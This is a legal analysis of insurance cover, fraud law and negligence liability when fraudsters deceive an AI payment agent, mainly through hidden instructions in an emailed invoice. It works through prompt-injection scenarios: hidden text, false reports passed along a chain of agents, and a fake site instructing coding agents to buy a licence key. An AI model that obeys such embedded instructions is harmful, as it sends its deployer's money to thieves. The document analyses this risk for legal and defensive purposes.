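In *Kennison v. Daire* (1986), a man had closed his bank account but kept the card. He used it to take $200 from a cash machine that was offline and could not check his account. The bank had programmed the machine to pay up to $200 when offline to anyone with a card and the matching PIN, so he argued that the bank had consented. The High Court of Australia upheld his conviction for larceny, a form of theft, because the machine could not consent on the bank's behalf and no person had done so.

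The decision makes it difficult for a fraudster to argue that the distributor's agent agreed to pay him. If software cannot be deceived because it has no mind, it cannot consent either. But the court convicted the man of theft, which may not help a policyholder whose cover requires fraud. A deployer also gives its agent far more discretion than the bank gave its cash machine, so a fraudster could argue that the deployer consented in advance to whatever payments the agent chose. That argument looks weak where the deployer authorised the agent to pay real suppliers.

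English law used to treat deception as something that happens to a human mind. Under the UK's Fraud Act 2006, a person commits fraud by dishonestly making a false representation in order to gain something or cause a loss, whether or not anyone believes it. A court therefore doesn't need to decide what a machine believes. Section 2(5) adds that a person can make a representation by submitting it to a system designed to receive, convey or respond to communications, "with or without human intervention". This wording covers a false invoice emailed to the distributor's agent.

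A bare hidden command is harder to classify, because "pay this account" is neither true nor false. But the Act also covers implied representations, and a command disguised to look like the deployer's own implies that the deployer gave it. Although the Act does not define "fraudulently" as used in an insurance contract, an insurer in England would find it hard to argue that conduct Parliament made a fraud offence was not fraudulent.

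### The brothers who trapped the trading bots

US federal prosecutors usually charge this kind of fraud as wire fraud, which requires a false statement capable of influencing the recipient's decision (a "material misrepresentation"). Two recent prosecutions in New York tested how this requirement applies when the recipient is software.

In April 2023, the brothers James and Anton Peraire-Bueno proposed eight token purchases on the cryptocurrency network Ethereum as bait for automated trading bots. These bots look for someone about to buy a token, buy it first, and sell it straight afterwards at a higher price. The bots arranged their own trades around the eight proposed purchases.

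The brothers were also acting as validators, who add blocks of transactions to Ethereum's permanent record. A program called a relay is supposed to hide a block's contents until the validator has signed a summary of it. The brothers signed a summary with two important fields set to zero. The relay released the contents anyway, and the brothers replaced their purchases with sales of the same tokens. The bots had spent about $25 million on tokens that were now nearly worthless. Prosecutors said the exploit took about 12 seconds.

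Prosecutors argued that the brothers had deceived their victims by switching the bait from purchases to sales, and had tricked the software with an invalid signature. The defence answered that the bait transactions contained no promise about the order of trades in the block, according to DL News' *Court dispatch*. In a joint motion published by the law firm Steptoe (2024), the defence also argued that the bots had simply made the trades their owners programmed. The brothers had never communicated with those owners, and at least two other users stood between them. The brothers' lawyers disclaimed the broad argument that "code is law", meaning that anything a program permits must be legal.

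Judge Jessica Clarke let the case proceed in July 2025, saying she needed more facts (Bloomberg Law, *MIT Grads Charged in $25 Million Ethereum Heist Must Face Trial*, 2025). The jury deadlocked that November after a three-week trial that Bloomberg Law described as highly technical (*MIT Grad Brothers Fraud Jury Unable to Reach a Verdict*, 2025). Clarke acquitted the brothers of every charge on November 16, 2026. *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal* (Chowdhary, 2026) explains that the relay never checked the two false fields. Clarke therefore found that the fields "had no effect on the behavior of its recipient" and could not be material. She also noted that Ethereum had no terms of use. She said she was not deciding whether the brothers' conduct was right, or whether it broke laws that prosecutors had not charged (Reuters, in The Jerusalem Post, *US judge acquits MIT-educated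 brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*).

Clarke's reasoning concerned whether the false fields changed what the software did, which a court can answer without deciding what software believes. She did not hold that machines cannot be deceived, so her ruling would help a fraudster who deceived an AI agent less than the headlines suggest. The distributor's agent read the false bank details and sent money to that account. Replaying the invoice with and without the hidden text could provide good evidence of the text's effect.

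The ruling would be more useful to someone who exploited trading agents in an open market, for example by listing a nearly worthless token, describing it accurately, and waiting for badly designed agents to overpay. That seller has taken advantage of the agents but has not lied to them. An invoice is different because it asserts that the recipient owes money, and a supplier's inbox is not a market in which everyone expects to be tricked.

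### Mango Markets

Avraham Eisenberg's case raised the same issue on Mango Markets, a platform where users borrowed cryptocurrency against collateral. The platform ran on smart contracts, programs that carry out transactions automatically when certain conditions are met. In October 2022 Eisenberg drove up the price of the platform's token, MNGO, partly by buying it on other exchanges. This raised the value that Mango's software assigned to his holdings, and he used them to take out about $110 million.

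A jury convicted Eisenberg in 2024, but Judge Arun Subramanian overturned the verdict in May 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader's Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025), the judge ruled that the evidence did not show that Eisenberg had made false representations to Mango Markets. He acquitted Eisenberg on one charge and vacated the convictions on the other two, which could be retried.

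Like Clarke, Subramanian found only that the prosecution had not proved a falsehood, not that software cannot receive one. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) also identifies a limit to the defence. What a platform's code permits can shape what its users may fairly expect from each other, but the court did not think Mango's code was relevant to whether Eisenberg's trades on other platforms were lawful. Similarly, a fraudster who posted false prices on a public website to mislead a purchasing agent could not defend those posts by pointing to the agent's permissive settings.

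Eisenberg's prosecutors have appealed his acquittal, arguing that Subramanian "ignored critical evidence", as DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg* reported early in 2026. The Second Circuit, which can restore the jury's verdict if it disagrees with Subramanian, does not appear to have ruled by early December. The Peraire-Bueno jury never reached a verdict, and the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Martin Linen Supply Co.* (1977) that prosecutors cannot appeal when a judge acquits after a hung jury. Clarke's ruling is therefore final for the brothers, but it does not bind other judges. A Second Circuit decision on Eisenberg would bind the federal trial courts in New York.

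### What this means for a policy that requires fraud

An acquittal does not prevent a victim from claiming on its own insurance. Prosecutors must prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt, while a policyholder generally has to show only that fraud was more likely than not. The victim was not a party to the criminal case, and "fraudulently" may have a broader meaning in a policy than in the wire fraud statute. Although the judges in *Interactive Communications* referred to the callers as "fraudsters" throughout, they assumed without deciding that the callers had fraudulently caused a transfer, so the case is weak authority on that point.

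The acquittals' value to an insurer depends on what the wrongdoer told the software. If the owner of one of the Ethereum bots claimed for its losses, the insurer could make a fairly strong argument from Clarke's ruling. The distributor's insurer would have a much weaker argument, because the wrongdoer passed off the invoice as a real supplier's.

Hidden commands fall between these cases. A command that imitates the deployer's instructions misrepresents who is giving it, so a policyholder has a good argument that using it is fraud. Fraud is harder to find if a stranger openly asks an agent for money, under their own name and with no false story. If the agent then empties the company's account, the company suffers a serious loss, even though the stranger may only have asked for money.

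### One agent, a human approver and a chain of agents

If a single agent acted without human review, the distributor has a strong argument that its loss was direct on either reading. The agent responded to the invoice by ordering payment, and the bank carried out the order. The insurer would have to show that the agent did something the fraud had not prompted, or persuade a court that software can be an intervening agency.

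Suppose a manager must approve every payment above $100,000. She receives the message "Pay usual supplier, $480,000" and taps "approve". The insurer can now point to a human decision, as in *SJ Computers*. In *American Tooling*, though, a colleague approved each wire and the insured company still won.

The outcome could depend on what the manager saw. If the message contained only the agent's description, she never had a chance to consider the new account number, and her approval looks like another effect of the fraud. If the screen showed the number with a warning that it didn't match the supplier's file, her position is closer to that of the controller in *Principle Solutions*, whose response to the bank's warning persuaded Judge Tjoflat to dissent. Her involvement makes it easier for the distributor to prove deception, because the fraudster has now misled a person, but it also gives the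 insurer a better argument that the loss did not result directly from the fraud.

A distributor might instead divide the work among three agents. One reads invoices, another matches them to orders, and a third makes payments. The hidden text leads the first agent to report that the supplier has changed banks and that someone has verified the new details. The other two act on that report without seeing the hidden text.

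A false assurance passed from one agent to the next is still a product of the fraud, even if an insurer counts each agent as a separate link. In *Principle Solutions*, the controller told her bank that the director had approved the payment because the fraudster had told her so, and the majority treated her statement as part of the causal chain. The result should differ if an agent adds its own error. If the matching agent mistakenly doubled the amount of the false invoice, the fraud would have caused the first $480,000 of the loss and the agent's error the rest.

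The chain may also pass through another company. If the paying agent sends the money to a payment firm that holds it overnight, and the distributor can cancel until morning, the insurer can argue that the payment becomes irreversible only the next day, as in InComm's case. The delay would matter most if someone at the distributor received a warning that night and did nothing.

The fraudster might also deceive the supplier's agent, which then sends the distributor's agent a genuine message containing false bank details. The lack of contact between the fraudster and the distributor is not a complete defence, because the law of deceit can cover someone who lies to one person intending them to repeat the lie to another. Proving the fraud would be harder, because the distributor would need the supplier's records to show that a fraudster had supplied the account number. If the supplier's agent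 had made the number up, there would be no fraud for the insurance to cover.

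## Checking the policy's definitions, exclusions and limits

If the policy does not cover this kind of fraud, a court does not consider whether the agent's act breaks the chain of causation. Many claims fail for that reason. In June 2026 two federal appeals courts ruled for insurers in cases of payment fraud by email. Neither had to decide what "directly" means, because an exclusion already barred the claim.

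A crime policy is usually a set of separate promises, called insuring agreements, each with its own definitions, limit and retention (the first part of a loss, which the insured bears). The policyholder must show that its loss fits one of these agreements, and the insurer must then prove any exclusion it relies on. Insurers wrote most of the clauses with a deceived employee in mind. When software is deceived instead, the distributor finds some clauses harder to satisfy but avoids some that have defeated other policyholders' claims.

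### Whether hidden text is a fraudulent "entry" of data

Some computer fraud cover applies only to a fraudulent "entry" of data into the insured's system. The leading decision on that wording is *Universal Am. Corp. v Nat'l Union Fire Ins. Co. of Pittsburgh, PA* (2015), from the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court. Universal American, a health insurer, let doctors and other providers send bills straight to its computers, which approved and paid most of them without manual review. It lost more than $18 million to bills for care that nobody had provided. Its computer systems fraud cover was limited to $10 million per loss.

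The court held that "fraudulent" described the act of entering data, not the data itself. The policy therefore covered fraud by hackers, but not false bills submitted by authorised users. Universal argued that a fraudulent entry must mean entering false information, but the court replied that the parties could have written "fraudulent data". It also pointed to an exclusion for fraudulent documents used as source material for electronic data or typed in by hand. That exclusion would have been pointless if the policy did not distinguish false content from improper access.

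Most of those bills were paid without any employee being deceived, but automation alone did not help the policyholder. An invoice that openly states false bank details and reaches the distributor's agent through the ordinary mailbox is much like one of Universal's bills, so the insurer would probably win under this wording.

The distributor has a better argument if its agent was deceived by hidden instructions. Medidata, whose employees followed emailed instructions from someone posing as an executive, also had a policy covering a fraudulent entry of data. Holland & Knight's *Getting Fooled Into Wiring Almost $5 Million To A Thief* explains how the trial judge reconciled Medidata's claim with *Universal American*. He held that the code disguising the sender violated the integrity of the company's email system, even though the fraudster had not hacked it in the narrow sense. The distributor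 could argue that hidden text also interferes with how a system works, whereas a false bill only gives it false information.

The insurer would answer that the agent processed the hidden words like any others, and that anyone could write to the mailbox. The distributor's reply is strongest if the hidden text imitated the format of the agent's standing instructions, because the fraudster was then posing as someone entitled to control the system.

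An exclusion for source documents could cause the distributor more trouble. The agent's software extracted text from the invoice, so an insurer could argue that the invoice was source material for that data. The distributor would reply that an emailed file is already electronic data. It can avoid most of this dispute if its policy covers the "use of any computer" to cause a fraudulent transfer, wording that the New York Court of Appeals called far broader.

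### Whether the fraudster misled the right kind of victim

Social engineering cover generally requires the fraudster to have misled someone, but policies differ on whom. The narrowest wording here is in a Florida title company's policy, which Carlton Fields' *No Coverage Under Cybercrime Endorsement for Florida Fraudulent Wire Transfer* quotes as requiring the "intentional misleading of Your employee" by a false statement on which an employee relied. Crime policies commonly define an employee as a "natural person", according to the insurance broker WTW's *AI driven fraud and corporate crime* (2026). An AI agent cannot meet that definition, so a distributor with this policy would probably recover nothing unless the fraudster had also misled a human approver.

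WTW reports that crime insurers continue to suggest that using AI will not affect an otherwise valid claim. The distributor should still ask its insurer to write this into the policy. The insurer Chubb advises buyers to check whether AI output counts as an "instruction" under their crime policy.

A policy that refers to "a person" could produce a very different result. In February 2022 Blue Compass, a dealer in recreational vehicles, received an email with new bank details that appeared to come from the builder of its new sales centre. Blue Compass later paid $1,251,068.34 into the fraudster's account. Its policy covered "Deception Fraud" up to $100,000, with a $25,000 retention. The policy also covered computer and funds transfer fraud up to $2 million, with a $50,000 retention, but excluded deception fraud losses from that cover. The insurer, Twin City, paid $100,000.

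Blue Compass therefore had to argue that it had not suffered deception fraud. The definition required someone to pose as a vendor or another listed contact, and a vendor had to sell "goods or services". Blue Compass said the builder sold neither services nor, in the relevant sense, goods, because its work produced a building. In *Blue Compass RV, L.L.C. v. Twin City Fire Insurance Company*, an unpublished decision of June 5, 2026, the Fifth Circuit held that construction work was plainly a service. It refused to consider a separate argument that the builder had sold real property, because Blue Compass had not developed that argument in the trial court.

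The distributor would have a much better argument against applying the same exclusion. The policy's definition of deception fraud required "the intentional misleading of a person" to get money out of the company. If the fraudster misled only software, there was no deception fraud, and the exclusion does not apply. The distributor could then claim under the computer fraud cover, provided its loss met that cover's definition. After the $50,000 retention, it would recover $370,000 of its $420,000 loss instead of $100,000.

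Twin City could respond that a company is a person in law and that the fraudster misled it through its agent. But the definition uses "the Insured" for the company and "a person" for whoever is misled, which suggests that the two need not be the same. If a Texas court thought both readings reasonable, it would have to adopt the policyholder's. A company could then have nearly four times as much cover for a payment that no employee had checked, which is unlikely to be what the insurer intended when it set the lower limit.

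A policy that covers fraud misleading "an Insured" suits the distributor better than one that says "your employee", because the company itself is insured. The company could argue that the fraudster misled it through its software. That argument has not been tested against the phrase "good faith reliance", which also appears in such policies.

### Whom the fraudster must impersonate

Gore, Kilpatrick & Dambrino, a Mississippi law firm, had a policy that covered an insured being misled, but it lost its claim because of who had misled it. In May 2024, a man calling himself David Casteel of Brooks Machinery hired the firm to collect a debt. The firm received a cheque for $158,850, apparently from the debtor, kept its $425 fee and wired the remaining $158,425 to the client. The cheque then bounced.

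Insurance Law Alert's *No Coverage Under Cyber Policy For Law Firm Defrauded By Imposter* (2026) reports that on March 31 a federal court dismissed a law firm's claim under its cyber policy. The policy covered an instruction that purported to come from someone "who exchanges, or is under contract to exchange, goods or services" with the firm. The claim failed because Casteel, whom the impostor was impersonating, had never been a client. The impostor had signed an engagement letter, but the court reasoned that if he was the client, he could not have been pretending to be one.

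National Law Review's *Mississippi Federal Court Finds Social Engineering Endorsement Required Pre-Existing Business Relationship* (2026) disagrees with that reading and adds that other insurers sell cover without the limiting phrase. The criticism has some force, because the firm believed it was dealing with a client and the instruction purported to come from that client. But the policy's use of "imposter" suggests that someone is imitating a real business contact.

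The distributor's invoice carried a real supplier's name, so it would satisfy even the strict reading. Losses are less certain to be covered when an agent shops for new suppliers. Zscaler found a fake software site with instructions for coding agents to buy a $3 licence key. The site posed as a seller the victim might never have dealt with, so a larger purchase from a similar site could fall outside this kind of cover.

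Other policies cover impersonation of an even narrower group. The bond that Hartford sold to the Office of the Special Deputy Receiver, the Illinois body that manages failed insurers, covered emailed instructions only if they appeared to come from a customer or someone acting for one. It would not cover a fake supplier invoice.

### Whether the payment occurred without "knowledge or consent"

Many crime policies also cover funds transfer fraud. A typical clause applies when someone fraudulently instructs a bank to pay money from the insured's account without the insured's "knowledge or consent". Taylor & Lieberman, the accounting firm that wired its client's money abroad, claimed under such a clause as well as under its computer fraud cover. The Ninth Circuit held that the firm knew about the transfers because it had requested them, even though it did not know that the emails behind them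 were false. The trial judge in *Medidata* held instead that employees' knowledge and consent did not make a transfer valid if the fraudster had obtained them by a trick.

The distributor has a stronger argument about knowledge than either company, since nobody there knew about the $480,000 payment when the agent made it. The insurer would have to treat information in the agent's software as the distributor's own knowledge. In *Studco*, the Fourth Circuit refused to treat software warnings as a credit union's knowledge when its employees had not read them. That case concerned payment law, not insurance, but the distributor could reasonably argue that its own unread records should be treated the same way.

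Lack of consent is harder to show, because the distributor had given the agent advance permission to spend up to $500,000. The distributor would have to argue, as it does against its bank, that it consented to payments to suppliers and not to a thief. Also, if it tells the bank that the payment was outside the agent's authority, it should not tell the insurer that the agent had authority to pay anyone.

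Some funds transfer clauses pose a further obstacle because they require someone else to have sent the bank an instruction while posing as the insured. Here, the distributor's own agent sent the instruction, using the distributor's credentials. The clause fits much better when a fraudster has taken over the agent's control panel.

### Exclusions for employees' input and emailed instructions

Even if a loss fits the definition of computer fraud, the policy may exclude most frauds that work through an employee. After a fraudster emailed them, employees of Aqua Star, a seafood company, changed a payee's bank details and sent four payments to the fraudster's account. In the Ninth Circuit's *Aqua Star (USA) Corp. v. Travelers Casualty and Surety* (2018), another unpublished decision, the court assumed that the policy's computer fraud cover applied. Aqua Star lost because the policy excluded loss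 "resulting directly or indirectly from the input of Electronic Data by a natural person" with authority to enter the company's computer system.

The distributor's agent is not a natural person, so its input should not trigger this exclusion. The insurer would therefore look for a human who entered something. It could rely on the word "indirectly" if a clerk uploaded the false invoice to the agent's work queue or a manager tapped "approve", since either could count as input by an authorised person. The administrator who set the agent's spending limit also entered data, but a court may well think that this only made the loss possible. If the invoice arrived by email and no employee touched it, the distributor has a strong argument that the exclusion does not apply. A company with this policy could lose its cover by adding a human approver, even though a careful approver makes the fraud less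 likely to succeed.

In the Seventh Circuit's *Office of the Special Deputy Receiver v. Hartford Fire Insurance Company*, decided on June 18, 2026, the exclusion did not depend on who entered the data. The Office's bond covered a fraudulent entry or change of data in terms almost identical to Universal American's. A rider, or amendment, added the narrow cover for emailed instructions from apparent customers and excluded any other loss, direct or indirect, from a good-faith transfer "in reliance upon a fraudulent instruction" emailed to the Office.

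The fraudster had used the chief financial officer's own account to email his colleagues. The Office argued that those messages moved within it and were not sent "to" it. The court called this semantics, since the employees who received the messages were part of the Office. The Office's better argument was that the rider's cover depended on who appeared to have sent the email, so the exclusion should too. The court replied that the parties had restricted the cover by sender but the exclusion only by recipient, and that it could not add words to the exclusion.

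The Office also objected that the exclusion took away computer fraud cover it had bought elsewhere in the bond. The court answered that all exclusions take away cover, and that an exclusion creates ambiguity only if it takes away all of the cover. This bond still covered computer fraud that did not rely on emailed instructions. The Office's claim against its other insurer, HSB, had survived the same stage of the case because that policy had different wording.

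A distributor with Hartford's bond could argue that the exclusion does not apply because software acts neither in good faith nor in reliance on anything. Illinois courts apply an exclusion only when its application is "clear and free from doubt". But Hartford's wording refers to the insured's good faith and reliance, not a natural person's, and a court could easily find that the company relied on the invoice through its agent. The argument would also be risky for a distributor that wanted to claim under social engineering cover that requires reliance.

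How the text reached the agent may matter more. If the agent had read the same instruction on a web page or in a file uploaded to a supplier portal, the exclusion would not apply, because nobody would have sent the instruction by email. The computer fraud cover could therefore include one loss and exclude another even though the same text deceived both agents.

Insurers can write an exclusion that avoids these distinctions. Carlton Fields' *Arizona Federal Court Finds False Pretenses Exclusion Bars Coverage* describes one in an estate agency's professional liability policy. The exclusion removed coverage for claims related to any transfer of funds "by anyone" that resulted from a trick. A policyholder could argue that software is not "anyone", but the word would still cover the bank that carried out the software's order.

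### Limits, retentions and verification

Once the distributor finds a clause that covers the loss, it still has to work out how much the insurer will pay. Both cyber and crime policies often have a sublimit of $250,000 or less for social engineering cover (DeField, Weeks and Moore, 2026, *What to Know About Cyber-Enabled Fraud and How Insurance Can Help*). With a $250,000 sublimit and a $25,000 retention, the distributor would recover $250,000 and bear the remaining $170,000. The retention makes no difference here because it comes off the loss before the sublimit applies, and the reduced loss still exceeds the sublimit.

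A large retention can make the cover worthless. DeField and colleagues give the example of a cyber policy with a $100,000 sublimit for fraudulent transfers and a $1 million retention. That policy would pay the distributor nothing. Cyber insurers often set such terms because they expect a crime policy to pay first. A company that makes large payments can buy excess crime cover above the sublimit, but it needs to confirm that the excess policy recognises payments made under the sublimit.

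An agent can also repeat its mistake before anyone notices, so the policy's rule for counting losses matters. National Law Review's *Texas Federal Court Reinforces Single Limit for Social Engineering Loss* (2026) reports that a federal court applied one limit to a fraud involving several payments, in a case about a builder and a false steel vendor. Treating many payments as one loss can also help the policyholder. Suppose an agent makes twenty payments of $30,000, and the coverage has a $2 million limit and a $50,000 retention. The insurer owes $550,000 if the payments count as one loss, but nothing if each is a separate loss, because each is smaller than the retention.

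Coverage can also depend on who owns the stolen money. RealPage, a property software company, lost money that belonged largely to others. Carlton Fields' *Fifth Circuit Affirms Finding of No Coverage for Phished Funds* explains that RealPage's insurer reimbursed only the company's own transaction fees, because the policy covered only funds that the company owned, leased or held. The distributor used its own money, but a company whose agent directs payments from clients' accounts should check this clause.

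Verification conditions are probably the policy terms most likely to leave an agent's deployer without cover. Some policies require employees to confirm a change of bank details by a separate call or email. Hartford Fire Insurance Company (2026) told the Seventh Circuit that its cover for emailed instructions required verification of transfers above $50,000. An agent that pays within a minute usually hasn't called anyone to confirm the change, and replying to the fraudster's own address doesn't verify anything. An insurer could reject even a good automated check if the policy says an employee must make the call.

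Companies often describe their payment controls when they apply for insurance. If the distributor said that its staff telephone every supplier who changes banks, and then handed the work to an agent that doesn't make those calls, the insurer may dispute the claim by arguing that the application was misleading. The outcome depends on when the distributor made the change, what it promised and whether it told the insurer at renewal.

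### Wording written for AI

Insurers have begun to mention AI expressly, but seldom in the crime policies that matter most to the distributor. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes exclusions, effective January 1, 2026, for harm arising out of generative AI. They are for use with the general liability forms of Verisk, a company that drafts standard wording for American insurers. General liability insurance mainly covers injury and damage to other people, so these exclusions do not affect a claim for the distributor's own stolen money under a crime policy.

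W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, has filed a broader "absolute" AI exclusion for liability insurance covering directors, professionals and benefit plan managers. A separate filing covers general liability and other lines. If the distributor sues the agent vendor and the vendor's professional liability policy excludes AI, the vendor may have to pay any judgment from its own funds, which may be small.

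Coalition, a cyber insurer, has taken the opposite approach. Its *Active Insurance is Built to Dominate the AI Risk Landscape* (2026) states that the company's policy defines a "security failure" to include AI-specific events, and names prompt injection as one of the concerns behind the change. It also calls AI "a tool of the business", which would support a claim by a distributor whose agent had paid a thief. But the company's example of covered payment fraud is an employee who wires $100,000 after hearing an imitation of the finance chief's voice. A security failure and a stolen payment can fall under different insuring agreements, so a buyer should ask for written confirmation that the payment cover includes a deceived agent.

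Most products sold specifically as AI insurance are liability policies, which pay when someone else has a claim against the insured, whereas the distributor has lost its own money. Armilla, which launched its policy with the Lloyd's insurer Chaucer in April 2025 and now offers limits of $25 million, insures liability for model errors and agent failures. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company offers up to $50 million, linked to an audit of the agent. HSB began selling AI liability cover to small businesses in March 2026. The distributor may gain more if its vendor holds such a policy than if it buys one itself.

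Munich Re's aiSure instead backs a vendor's promise to its customers that an AI system will perform to a certain standard. This could help the distributor if its contract with the vendor contains such a guarantee, and if paying a fraudster counts as a failure to meet it.

### How much of this cover exists

Leung and colleagues tried to map the whole market by comparing 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products, existing lines and exclusions. Three people independently classified each of the 1,430 combinations from insurers' public materials, regulatory filings and trade reports. They used language models to help find sources and check consistency. They found no applicable public position for 969 combinations. Of the other 461, they classified 243 (52.7%) as expressly covered, 127 (27.5%) as unclear and 91 (19.7%) as excluded.

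These percentages do not mean that insurers would pay half of AI claims. The researchers counted a threat as covered if an insurer's product page named it, without seeing the contract, and they describe their figure for express cover as an upper bound. Their method also gives a new specialist product the same weight as an entire established line. They list prompt injection and indirect prompt injection separately, though they accept that the two almost always coincide for insurance purposes.

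The study is especially unhelpful on the distributor's crime claim. It treats crime and social engineering insurance as a single item, so it cannot distinguish policies that refer to "your employee" from those that refer to "a person". It calls this cover a "gray zone", but the uncertainty it identifies is whether AI-generated content counts as a direct communication, which concerns criminals who use AI to deceive people rather than those who deceive AI.

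Leung and colleagues expect cyber insurance to remain the main source of cover for prompt injection, with AI products adding protection for model errors and agent failures. One example they give of unclear wording is whether an injection counts as unauthorised access to a computer system, a question close to the dispute in *Universal American*. Even if a policy clearly treats injection as unauthorised access, the distributor may not recover its money. DeField and colleagues point out that many standard cyber policies exclude fraudulent transfers, so an insurer could pay to investigate the compromised agent and still refuse to replace the $420,000.

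The researchers had no claims data, and the newest AI policies are less than two years old. In a companion study, they compared their list of threats with 3,054 publicly reported incidents and found little connection between how often a threat occurred and how many products covered it. Seven products expressly covered model drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change, although none of the recorded incidents involved it. Only three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat.

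### The clauses compared

The table assumes that the agent paid without human approval unless it states otherwise.

| Clause | Deceived employee | Deceived agent |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent "entry" of data | Probably not met by false content alone; met in *Medidata* by code that disguised the sender | Probably not met by openly false facts; arguable for hidden instructions |
| "Use of any computer" to cause a fraudulent transfer | Often met, but courts disagree about direct loss | Probably met, with fewer human decisions for the insurer to cite |
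| Misleading of "your employee" | Met | Probably not met unless the fraudster also misled a human approver |
| Misleading of "a person" | Met, which may confine the claim to a low limit | Arguably not met, which may open a higher limit |
| Misleading of "an Insured" | Met if the employee acted for the company | Probably met, though reliance by software is untested |
| Impersonation of an existing business contact | Met by a real supplier's name, but not by an invented client | Same, with more risk for agents that buy from new sellers |
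| Transfer without "knowledge or consent" | Courts disagree | Stronger on knowledge; consent depends on the agent's authority |
| Exclusion for input by an authorised "natural person" | Applies | Probably does not apply unless a person entered or approved something |
| Exclusion for emailed fraudulent instructions | Applies | Probably applies to an emailed invoice, but not to a web page |
| Requirement that an employee verify new bank details | Met if the employee made the required check | Often not met |
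| Broad AI exclusion, if the insurer adds one to a crime policy | May apply if the criminal used AI | Likely to apply |

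## Testing whether the fraudster's crime relieves a careless deployer or developer

An insurer that pays the distributor's claim could sue the agent vendor or the developer for negligence to recover the money, and so could a distributor whose insurer refuses to pay. The distributor could also be a defendant. Suppose the stolen $420,000 belonged to a customer, who had left it with the distributor as a deposit on a large order. The customer, who did not choose the agent or set its limit, could sue the distributor for taking poor care of the money.

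All three defendants can raise the same defence, that a criminal stole the money. In the insurance cases, courts asked whether someone's response to the fraud came between the fraud and the loss. In a negligence case, the carelessness usually comes before the fraud, so a court must decide whether the fraud is a superseding cause.

### When a crime is a superseding cause

American courts take much of their law on this question from the Restatements, which are summaries of the common law published by the American Law Institute, an organisation of judges, lawyers and academics. A Restatement is not binding until a court adopts it.

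Under section 448 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), if careless conduct only gives a criminal an opportunity, the crime is a superseding cause unless the defendant realised, or should have realised, that someone might take the opportunity. Under section 449, the crime does not prevent liability if the defendant's conduct was careless partly because it made the crime likely.

Section 34 of the *Restatement (Third)* applies the same test to crimes, accidents and forces of nature, limiting liability to "those harms that result from the risks that made the actor's conduct tortious". It appears in a volume on physical and emotional harm, so a defendant could argue that it does not govern stolen money. But its reasoning does not depend on the kind of harm, and section 449 leads to the same result.

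In *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), an English decorator left a house unlocked for about two hours while he fetched wallpaper, and a thief took jewellery. The Court of Appeal held the decorator liable because theft was what he should have guarded against. If the theft had excused him, his duty to lock up would not have protected the owner against thieves. Kowert (2017), in *The Foreseeability of Human–Artificial Intelligence Interactions*, quotes Judge Richard Posner making the same point about a zoo, which cannot let a tiger escape and then avoid liability by blaming the tiger.

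The rule still excuses some careless people. Suppose the vendor had carelessly sold the distributor an agent that miscalculated sales tax. That carelessness created a risk of wrong tax bills, which has nothing to do with the fraudster's theft. The vendor would not be liable for the $420,000 on that ground, although it might be on another.

Older cases excused careless defendants far more readily. In *Watson* (Kentucky, 1910), a railway carelessly spilled gasoline in a street, and it exploded. The court held that the railway would escape liability if the man who ignited the gasoline had done so on purpose, but not if he had been lighting a cigar. Kowert attributes such results partly to the rules of the time, which gave courts no good way to divide a loss. A judge who thought it unfair to make a careless railway pay for all the damage an arsonist caused could only let the railway off. Most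 states now let juries assign percentages of fault, and most courts ask whether the crime was foreseeable, as they would for any other intervening act.

Kowert adds that some courts still give crimes special weight in borderline cases. In *Kent v. Commonwealth*, a Massachusetts parole board released a murderer who later shot a police officer, and the court held that the state was not liable because the shooting was too unforeseeable. A defendant in an agent case would want to rely on *Kent*, but the comparison is poor if the defendant had put an agent in charge of an inbox that receives false invoices every month, because fraud there is foreseeable.

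### Data thefts as precedents

Lawsuits over stolen data are the closest developed body of law, because they involve a stranger who exploited the defendant's failure to protect a computer system. In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), thieves took the personal details of about 62,000 current and former employees of a Pennsylvania hospital group and used some of them to claim false tax refunds. The employees said that UPMC had stored the data without proper encryption, firewalls or login checks. UPMC argued that it had no duty to protect them from criminals.

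The Pennsylvania Supreme Court let the claim proceed. UPMC had required employees to hand over their data and then kept it on computers connected to the internet. If the storage was as weak as the employees alleged, UPMC had created a risk of theft, so the thieves' crime did not relieve it of its duty.

In 2013, hackers stole the details of about 40 million cards from the retailer Target. The banks that had issued the cards sued Target to recover what they spent refunding fraudulent charges and replacing cards. They alleged that Target had switched off part of its security system and ignored warnings. In 2014, a federal judge in Minnesota allowed the negligence claim to go ahead, even though the hackers had plainly caused the harm too. The parties later settled.

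Both rulings came before trial, so neither court found that the defendant had been careless. Other states have been less willing to recognise a duty. Georgia's highest court held in 2019 that a state agency owed no general duty to protect people's personal data from accidental disclosure. A customer suing the distributor has an easier case than a stranger whose data has leaked, because the customer entrusted the distributor with money. But the customer's loss is purely financial, which can defeat a negligence claim on separate grounds.

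### What a careful deployer would have done

Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, points out that a deployer's duty comes from its relationship with the victim, such as a doctor's with a patient. Deploying an agent does not in itself create a duty to everyone the agent might affect. Using an agent also does not raise the standard of care, so the distributor must look after the deposit as carefully as it would if a clerk paid the bills.

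Courts often assess care with a formula from Judge Learned Hand. A precaution is required if its burden (B) is less than the probability of the harm (P) times the size of the loss (L). Suppose the distributor receives 200 notices of new bank details a year, and calling the supplier to confirm each one costs $15 in staff time, or $3,000 a year. If there is a 1% chance each year of losing $420,000 without the calls, the expected annual loss is $4,200. If the calls would prevent nearly all of that loss, the distributor is careless not to make them.

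If the chance is only 0.5%, the expected loss falls to $2,100, and under the formula the deployer no longer has to call about every bill. But calling about the 20 largest would cost $300 and protect most of the money. Although courts seldom have figures this exact, the calculation shows why a deployer can be reasonable in letting an agent pay small bills unchecked but careless in letting it pay a large one unchecked.

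Kowert makes a similar point with the example of a driver who has the right of way. The driver should watch the side road but need not brake at every junction. But if another car is approaching the stop sign too fast to stop, the driver should slow down. A request to send $480,000 to an account the supplier has never used is a fairly clear sign of danger.

Herbosch judges a deployer's care by whether it chose a suitable agent and whether it supervised that agent properly. Where nobody can check each action, suitability matters more, and it remains in question after the purchase. A distributor that chose a suitable agent may still be careless later if it learns of an attack on the agent and changes nothing.

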